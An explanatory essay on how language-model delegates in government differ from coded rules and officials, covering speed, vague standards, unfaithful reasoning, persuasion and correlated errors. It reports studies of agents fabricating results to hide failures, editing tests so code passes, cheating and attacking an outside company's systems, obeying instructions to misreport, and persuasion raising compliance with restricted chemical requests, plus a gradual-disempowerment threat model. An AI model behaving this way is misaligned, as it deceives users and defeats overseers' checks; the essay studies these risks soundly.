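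A fast system can also complete a decision before anyone has looked at it. A checker can prevent irreversible harm only if the quickest useful check takes less time than the harm takes to occur. Otherwise, even an excellent checker can only discover the harm afterwards. When a benefits office suspends a payment, it may have days before the family misses its rent, which is enough time for a phone call. A president told of incoming missiles has minutes. In share trading, where Danzig reports that machines start about three-quarters of American trades, the time can be a small fraction of a second. No person can check a trade that quickly, so exchanges and firms rely on limits that they set beforehand and on trading halts afterwards.

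A delegate that acts too fast to be checked meets one part of the test for a difference in kind, because it defeats a safeguard that worked on human traders. But trading software defeated that safeguard long before language models did, so the failure isn't new. Language models are also usually slower than coded rules. Nevada's tool needs minutes for each ruling, while a computer can apply a formula like Robodebt's almost instantly.

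Language models change which kinds of work can be done quickly. They can read letters, weigh evidence, draft legal opinions and write policies, all of which used to take people days or months. That delay gave others a chance to object. Government lawyers, for example, objected to Robodebt before it began, although officials later ignored them. Schmitz and Bryson cite the philosopher Joseph Heath's view that a slow civil service can steady a government that changes direction too sharply. The Knight essay cites Kevin Baker's warning that military AI may treat deliberation as "latency", an engineer's word for a delay to eliminate. Nobody designed most of these delays as safeguards, so an office could remove them without realising that it had removed a check.

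A government can restore time for reflection by requiring a waiting period before a new scheme takes effect. If that is enough, the problem was only one of degree. Danzig's concern about pace is harder to address this way. Societies developed their controls on markets and bureaucracies over centuries, and he expects AI to leave "less time for reflection and reaction". A waiting period in one department doesn't slow AI's spread through the others. It is also hard to maintain when a rival gains by not waiting, as in trading or war. In those settings, people have to set a system's limits before it starts, because they won't have time to judge each decision.

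## Apart from persuasion, how does a language model differ from a rule or an official?

People who set limits in advance have to put them into words, some of which will be vague. A benefits rule might ask claimants to report a change within a "reasonable" time. A programmer has to turn that phrase into a number of days before a coded rule can apply it, but an official or a language model can apply the phrase as it stands.

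Apart from any power to persuade its overseers, a language model might differ from older delegates because outsiders can persuade it, it obeys instructions an official would refuse, its copies make the same mistakes, or it pursues aims nobody gave it. Like speed, each of these has to meet the test for a difference in kind.

### Judgement without a written rule

In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to comply with a law prohibiting library books that depict "sex acts". It asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having staff review each book. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the case to illustrate ambiguity collapse, in which a model gives a single answer about a term that has several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. The Bible, for example, is a borderline case because some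 passages allude to sex acts, but a yes or no from the model hides that ambiguity.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle vague terms all the time, but they give three reasons for treating models separately. First, one model answers very many questions, so its tendencies spread widely. Second, people may treat its polished answer as final when they would have taken a colleague's as a starting point for discussion. Third, a model's interpretation usually lacks the known author, record of reasoning and route of appeal that an institution's usually has.

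The first of these is a matter of scale. The third depends on the office, since claimants in Nevada can still appeal against a ruling that a model drafted. A more distinctive difference seems to be that nobody can read the standard the model applied. When the designers of the Dutch student finance software misread the rule on travel allowances, their reading was in the code, and a court could reject it. A model's reading of "reasonable" isn't written down anywhere, so an office can only infer it from the results.

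The interpretation of a written rule can also change with the model's supplier. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues, who asked several models to judge the same scenarios under written principles that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of the scenarios. Reasonable people disagree about that too, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues think full agreement might have been worse, because it would have hidden that there was a choice to make. But an office that switched from one of these models to another could change its policy without anyone deciding to.

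More time wouldn't solve these problems. Even if the school district had screened one book a day, it would still have received an unexplained yes or no. But unwritten standards long predate language models. Dutch grants officials gave girls less money because they could sew, which no written rule required. Coded rules also have hidden borderline cases. The US tax authority's online assistant asks taxpayers whether an expense was "necessary", accepts only a yes or a no, and can leave them relying on an answer that a court later rejects.

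An office can also test a model's standard in a way it could never test an official's. It can run a thousand borderline files through the model, changing one fact at a time to see where the answer changes. No official would agree to judge so many files, or judge the nine-hundredth as she judged the first. The office can then write its own definition into the model's instructions, but that is again a written procedure that fits some cases badly. Or it can have the model set out the competing readings and let a person choose.

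### Do the stated reasons explain the answer?

People usually check an unwritten judgement by asking for reasons. Many language models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that this text can be persuasive even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper argues that the working counts as an explanation only if its steps helped to cause the answer.

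To test whether a model's working shows how it reached its answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that points to one of the answers. If the model then gives that answer, they check whether its working mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which models trained by trial and reward to reason mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. Their working is still more faithful than that of models without such training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model sometimes continues its working long after it has settled on an answer, but also that the working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem.

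If that is right, the reasoning a model writes out for a long benefit calculation deserves more trust than the reasoning it writes out for a verdict that a delay was "unreasonable", because it can reach that verdict without writing out any reasoning. Unfortunately, readers most need the reasons in vague cases like the second.

The explanations a model gives afterwards also seem unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models, most of them current, to match answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. It then gave each model the correct matches and asked it to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and 68 of them mentioned stereotypes, but this self-criticism didn't correct its judgements. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as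 plausible text than as an account of what produced the model's answer.

People do this too. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares these explanations with the findings of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people often give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and mostly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason.

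Legal systems deal with this by asking whether the stated reasons support the decision, whatever the official was thinking. Nevada's referees can treat a draft ruling the same way, and a reason that didn't produce the model's answer may still justify it. But such a reason is a poor guide to how the model will decide the next case. Suppose a model rejected an appeal because the letter was badly spelt, and then cited a missed deadline. The deadline may be a sound ground for that ruling, but the next person who spells badly is also at risk, and a referee couldn't tell that from reading the ruling.

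An office can check whether spelling mistakes affected a model's decision by correcting them and submitting the file again. It can't run the same test on an official, who can't forget the case and decide it afresh. Giving reasons that don't reflect how a decision was made is an old failure, but an office has a better way to catch it in models, provided somebody thinks to test the factor that mattered.

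### A delegate that outsiders can talk round

Flattery or a sad story has no effect on a formula, but it may influence a language model. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference persuasion makes. The team tested the seven principles of persuasion that one of its members, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, is known for, including authority, flattery and shared identity. Every request was for help making a regulated drug or chemical, which the models are supposed to refuse.

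For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote one message that used it and a similar message that didn't. They tried both versions on three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) with six substances, and ran each combination 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied with 35.3% of the plain requests and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

The effect varied widely between tactics. Compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the model was first brought to agree to a milder request, but only from 19% to 26% when the message used praise and other appeals to liking. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the message described the person asking as a stranger and 66% when it described her as a sister. Meincke and colleagues caution that such differences depend heavily on the wording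 of each message and so don't show which principle of persuasion is strongest.

In the team's 2025 study of an older model, GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33% to 72%. The smaller effect in 2026 suggests that newer models resist persuasion better, and the reasoning of some included the observation that the user was trying to flatter them. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one asked the model only to insult the user, which is a much easier request to agree to. The three newer models are also the smaller, cheaper ones in their companies' ranges, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

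Persuasion may matter less than repetition. If a model had a 35.3% chance of complying each time, someone who made the plain request twice in separate conversations would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.647², or 58%. That is better than one persuasive attempt. (The real chances vary from request to request, and where a model always refuses, asking again achieves nothing.)

A newer experiment, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), tested influence from other AI agents. It put agents into 420 teams, gave them an opportunity to cheat, and varied whether a teammate posted an honest message in the team chat, a deviant one or none. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate, 78% with a silent one and 98% with a deviant one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in any condition, although they nearly always read the messages. GPT-5.6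 Sol always cheated and never read them. Models in 2026 therefore differ in how easily other agents sway them, at least on this task. A model that others can't influence may still be a poor choice for an office, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated whatever its teammate did.

Officials fall for flattery and sad stories too, so this weakness is new only in comparison with coded rules. An office that replaces a formula with a language model brings back a problem the formula had removed. Repeated attempts are also easier with a model, because it usually starts each conversation with no memory of the others, while a clerk who hears six different stories from the same claimant will probably notice. A story that works on one copy of the model is likely to work on the copies in other offices.

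The office can deal with much of this by recording attempts, limiting how many each person can make and referring repeated attempts to staff. Since slowing the conversation down helps, the difference looks like one of degree.

### Would it refuse a bad order?

An official who thinks an order is wrong can refuse it, and the person giving the order knows this. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied both what people ask a delegate to do and whether the delegate does it. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

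Others delegated the reporting to a simple program. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, and about 75% of them asked for honest reports. Some chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, and about 50% of them chose the honest set. The rest turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% of them set it to full accuracy. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit people had to be. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" is telling the program to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports without specifying any.

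None of these programs was a language model. In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with written rules. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person. In a similar experiment on tax, people told machines to declare slightly less income than they told other people to declare, on average 83% compared with 85%. Ordinary language therefore did not make people much more dishonest. The danger is in vague goals, which an office can easily give a language model, for example by telling it to reduce spending on a benefit.

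The delegates' behavior differed more. People acting as agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Three of the four models usually still cheated most of the time in the dice task when given a general reminder about honesty or told that misreporting was dishonest. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked much better. But someone has to foresee the exact form of cheating to write such a ban, and a dishonest manager is unlikely to add it.

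The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often. The people were also less of an obstacle than the figures suggest. If each agent has a 30% chance of obeying, a manager who asks three of them has a 66% chance of finding one who will (1 − 0.7³). But he may also have revealed his plan to people who refused and could report him, whereas no person learns of the plan when a model refuses. The model's records might still expose him, since Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence, but only if someone other than the manager reads them.

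*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to whole states. It argues that governments respond to their people partly because of elections and partly because they need people's cooperation. Citizens pay taxes, do the work and staff the offices, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to do it. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. If AI takes over the work of officials, workers and soldiers, every government could end up in that position, and citizens could be left with the right to vote but little other influence over the state. No AI system would have to plan a takeover for this to happen, and each replacement might make sense by itself.

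Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios show a society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, even though people form movements, fight over new technologies and sometimes reverse a trend. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

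The reply is convincing about the early stages, when a strike by officials or a tax revolt would still hurt a government. It is less convincing about the later ones, because such opposition gets much of its force from the government's dependence on its people, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will resist while the government still needs them. No state has yet replaced most of its officials and soldiers, so there is no example to settle it.

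Slowing the process down has worked as a check on officials, but it wouldn't make an obedient model more likely to refuse. Coded rules can't refuse either, and Robodebt's software produced unlawful debts for years. But language models can take over a wider range of jobs than coded rules can. Robodebt replaced the staff who checked files, but the department still had lawyers, who objected in 2014. If a department also had a model draft its legal advice, nobody might raise that objection.

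An office that replaced officials with a language model wouldn't necessarily lose their ability to object to or refuse orders. A model could point out that averaging was unlawful, and developers can train models to refuse certain orders. But the developer would then decide which orders the office's staff could not give. That would give a private company influence over government that it didn't have when each official decided for herself. A government may well insist on a model without such limits.

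### Are five models better than one?

An office worried about one model's mistakes could ask several and follow the majority. In the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem, a majority of five independent members, each right 70% of the time, was right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that five advisers of the same accuracy simply give one shared answer in 60% of cases and vote independently in the rest. The majority is then right with probability

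0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.84 ≈ 0.75.

The four extra advisers raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, and adding more advisers of this sort could never raise it above 82%.

Actual models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from over 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. (The 60% in the example is a different quantity because it includes shared correct answers.) Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

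Later work finds the same tendency in other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on language questions and found that the panel carried only as much information as about two independent voters. Adding models beyond the fifth made almost no difference. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared what people in nine countries said mattered in their cultures with the answers given by three companies' models. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly.

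In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast whether 568 events would happen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measured error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, since both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Spiro also found no sign that the models' biases had spread to a community of skilled human forecasters, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

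*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline. Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would share some mistakes.

Shared errors affect the people being judged as well as committees. Researchers worry that when many institutions decide with the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture, someone could be shut out everywhere at once. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰).

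That comparison sounds worse than it is, because exclusion from every job isn't evidence of a mistake. If all 20 employers had ranked the applicants perfectly, they would have chosen the same top quarter, and the other 75% would have got no interview. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion. They conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, although they think some objections to it have force.

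It is more worrying when models share a preference that has nothing to do with merit. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, took 566 real CVs and rewrote the opening paragraph of each in several ways, changing only the applicant's attitude to AI. All seven models they tested tended to prefer other versions to the one that stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge of decisions. The models came from four companies, so an employer who sought a second opinion from another company's model would probably have got the same bias.

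The researchers then had GPT-4o play the members of company boards. Boards of AI enthusiasts approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, and boards of sceptics approved 14.9%, though both approved nearly all the sound ones. A model told to act as a sceptic will object more, so this is weak evidence about real directors. Still, the hiring result suggests one way models could reduce the number of people inclined to check them.

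Repeating one mistake across thousands of files is not new, as Robodebt showed, and people who read the same misleading file also make the same mistakes. More time doesn't fix either problem. Shared errors make a second opinion less useful, because a second model may seem independent and give a differently worded explanation while making the same mistake. A second opinion still works as a check if it comes from a source with different weaknesses. Before stopping a payment, an office would usually learn more by phoning the employer than by asking another model.

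### Aims that nobody gave it

Niskanen's bureau uses what it knows to get a larger budget. Language models don't seek budgets, but agents built on them sometimes act against their users' wishes. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents tasks they couldn't complete properly, for example because a source of information was unavailable. Agents based on the 11 models tested typically hid the failure from the user by guessing results, substituting other sources or making up files. Telling the agents not to do this helped only a little. Guo and colleagues compare this behavior to staff lying to their superiors to look good or avoid punishment.

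*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports something similar from coding tasks that agents could not finish honestly because the test their code had to pass was wrong. Some agents edited the test, and others rewrote correct code to satisfy it. Three models cheated in a total of 264 episodes, and they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them (27%). The study also asked models what they would do in such dilemmas. Their answers were only weakly related to what they did, though the study compared too few models to be sure. Asking an agent what it would do may therefore be a poor way to screen it.

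Agents can also go well beyond their task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together to cheat on it and attacked an outside company's systems, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

Training rewards a model when a test or a rater counts its work as successful, so the model can learn to get its work counted as successful without doing it well. It doesn't need desires like a person's to learn this. Officials can behave the same way. A clerk whose manager counts closed cases may close some that should stay open, and giving the clerk more time won't help while the target stays the same.

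A legislature knows to audit a bureau's budget because it can guess what the bureau wants. A language model's aims are harder to guess. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, agents with the same task and the same opportunity to cheat did so anywhere from never to always, depending on the model, so knowing an agent's job does little to predict its behavior. A probation period, which Danzig expects for AI, would reveal more, but the office using the model would have to restart it whenever the supplier replaced the model.

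## How persuasive are language models, and why?

An agent that hides a failure does more damage if it can also persuade people to accept its work. Researchers have tested how well language models change people's minds, mostly with members of the public and mostly on politics. The persuasive effect of a message or conversation is how much it changes people's stated views or behaviour, compared with a control group. If agreement with a policy rises by 14 points on a 100-point scale after a persuasive chat, and by 1 point in the control group, the effect is 13 points.

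### A contest with debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far compared models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which models or people tried to persuade 6,923 participants. Kobi Hackenburg, who led three of the main studies in this field, works at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The team registered its plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

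The first three experiments had the same basic design. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy. A program then paired them at random with a human persuader or a language model, without telling them which. The two exchanged typed messages, usually six rounds over 14 minutes, and the participant rated the statement again. People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, so the comparison removes any change caused just by answering twice or talking to a machine.

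The researchers gave the human experts a lot of help. The debaters voted for the statements they expected to argue best and got about eight hours of paid research time. The best performers could win £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have said in their place.

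The models shifted views by about 13 points. The table shows how the human groups compared.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 from a contest among 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
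| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The gap for coached debaters comes from one experiment, while the other gaps pool three. In that experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, and their improvement after it was small enough to be due to chance.

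No individual did better than the AI's average, although the researchers made 318 separate estimates. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. After talking to a model, 48% of people who initially opposed the statement supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether writing more text, faster, explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

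The slower models also made fewer claims that somebody could look up, such as what a policy costs, with the average falling from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

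This explanation is plausible but not fully proven. The experiment changed the length and the delay together, so it can't separate their effects, and it didn't randomize the number of claims. The coached debaters also don't fit the pattern well. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 a conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims, or the number of claims matters less than the pattern suggests.

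It also isn't clear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves.

Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from wrong claims as from right ones.

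### What makes one model more persuasive than another?

An earlier, larger project compared 19 models by having them argue about 707 political issues with British adults. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports 76,977 participants across its three experiments. That figure may count some people more than once, since *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives the number as more than 42,000.

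Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

In their own post-training, the researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a listener's view the most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive model, and a developer's safeguards on its largest models wouldn't prevent this.

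In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each person's background and opinions, a common worry about AI, added less than half a point on average. Instructions made a bigger difference. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some popular techniques did worse than that basic instruction, including "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views.

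Telling the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts also made it less accurate. It made more than 25 checkable claims a conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a model combining every method that increased persuasion would shift views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

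False claims are not necessarily more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

Requiring a model to be accurate limits its persuasion more when the truth is mostly on one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models with permission to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theory.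 The result probably differs from the political experiments because true facts support both sides of most policy debates, while few support a conspiracy theory. A later correction reversed the effect, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused nearly every time to argue for a conspiracy.

### Do facts always help?

Not every study finds that concentrating on facts makes models more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage, and compared four of the models with real campaign advertisements. On immigration, talking to a model raised the share of people who supported the policy by about 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but the 5.9 is an adjusted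 estimate from an earlier study, because a technical fault had left viewers with a blank page. Because these are changes in the share of supporters, they aren't comparable with Hackenburg's shifts on a 100-point scale.

The comparison also favours the models in one respect, because the conversations typically ran to seven turns while the advertisements lasted a minute at most. The experiment doesn't measure what each method achieves for the attention it demands, which a campaign would want to know.

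Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling the models to concentrate on facts made no overall difference, though it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for the strategies used. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link with how much people's views shifted. Suggesting something the person could do, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link, and openly rebutting the person was associated with smaller shifts. These links may not be causal, since a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already being persuaded.

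The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because the number of facts a model supplies doesn't depend only on whether it was told to use them. In the second of the two American experiments, the chatbots typically wrote 757 words to the participant's 68, so even those not told to use facts may have given people plenty of information. Still, GPT-5's large drop is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more information persuades more.

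A third study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), emphasises confidence. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

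Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when arguing for the wrong answer, where it succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. People got 70% of the questions right on their own, 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55% when Claude did. Their score rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer. Most people still rejected the wrong answer, whoever was arguing for it.

The advantage depended on the model and on how long people had dealt with it. DeepSeek v3, tested later against the same human results, had no clear overall lead, though it was better than people at promoting wrong answers. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question, so most of it had gone by the tenth. People also seem to have learned from Claude's mistakes. After it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed confident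 of the right one, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

Liu and colleagues link Claude's success to its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". Hackenburg and colleagues found no such link in their contest with the debaters. Their models used fewer of these words than the humans did, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The setting may explain the difference, because a brief exchange about a trivia question leaves little room for evidence, so a listener may have to go by how sure the speaker sounds.

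### Petitions and donations

A changed opinion doesn't always lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

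The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts was one of the best ways to change people's views but the weakest of eight ways to get them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the methods. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so the model was often getting people to act on a view they already held.

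Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that opinion studies may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is fair, but they looked for a link between effects on opinion and effects on behaviour across only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other. Those eight all produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so even a real link would be hard to detect.

The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts also tested whether persuasion could get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with a neutral conversation, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p. They had instructed the model to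 explain what a donation would achieve, so facts about the results of an action can evidently move people to take it.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may treat a fraction of a pound very differently from the donations canvassers normally ask for. The objection applies to the petitions too, since signing one takes only a few minutes and leads to some unwanted email. Neither experiment shows that a model could talk someone into risking their job or a large sum of money.

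### Do the effects last?

In September 2026 the researchers asked everyone from the contest to answer the questions again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments did, five to ten months later (median ten). Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

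In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. Together, the results suggest that most of the change disappears within weeks or months, though a little lasts for a long time. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these studies didn't test that.

Such a steep decline matters a great deal to a campaign that talks to voters in spring about an election in autumn. It offers less protection to someone who acts on the conversation straight away, because they may be unable to undo what they signed if they later return to their original view.

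### Would it work outside an experiment?

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid for it. Real audiences are harder to reach. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of voters replied when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent them messages from a chatbot. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence, since many things affect an election and an advertisement isn't a conversation. But the low response rate supports Simon's argument that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

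Linch gives more weight to this lack of visible influence than to the experiments, and guesses that AI falls between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, which includes diplomacy, building relationships and holding a crowd's attention as well as typed debate. Linch also cites a 2025 review of seven studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Those studies used older models, and Tadepalli points out that the results varied with the model and with whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message.

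The need to win attention limits political campaigns, but it would protect an office much less, because someone whose job is to read a model's drafts already gives them her attention.

The contest with the experts also has limits. The persuaders and listeners were strangers, so it is weak evidence of how a model would compare with a colleague or doctor whom the listener trusts. They communicated only by typing, which suits a language model. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they concede that the rules may have slowed people down, and speed was the AI's main advantage.

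Listeners' beliefs about a model can also affect how persuasive it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, and found it less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. In other research, labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. So a reason to doubt the source may help listeners resist persuasion more than knowing that the source is a machine.

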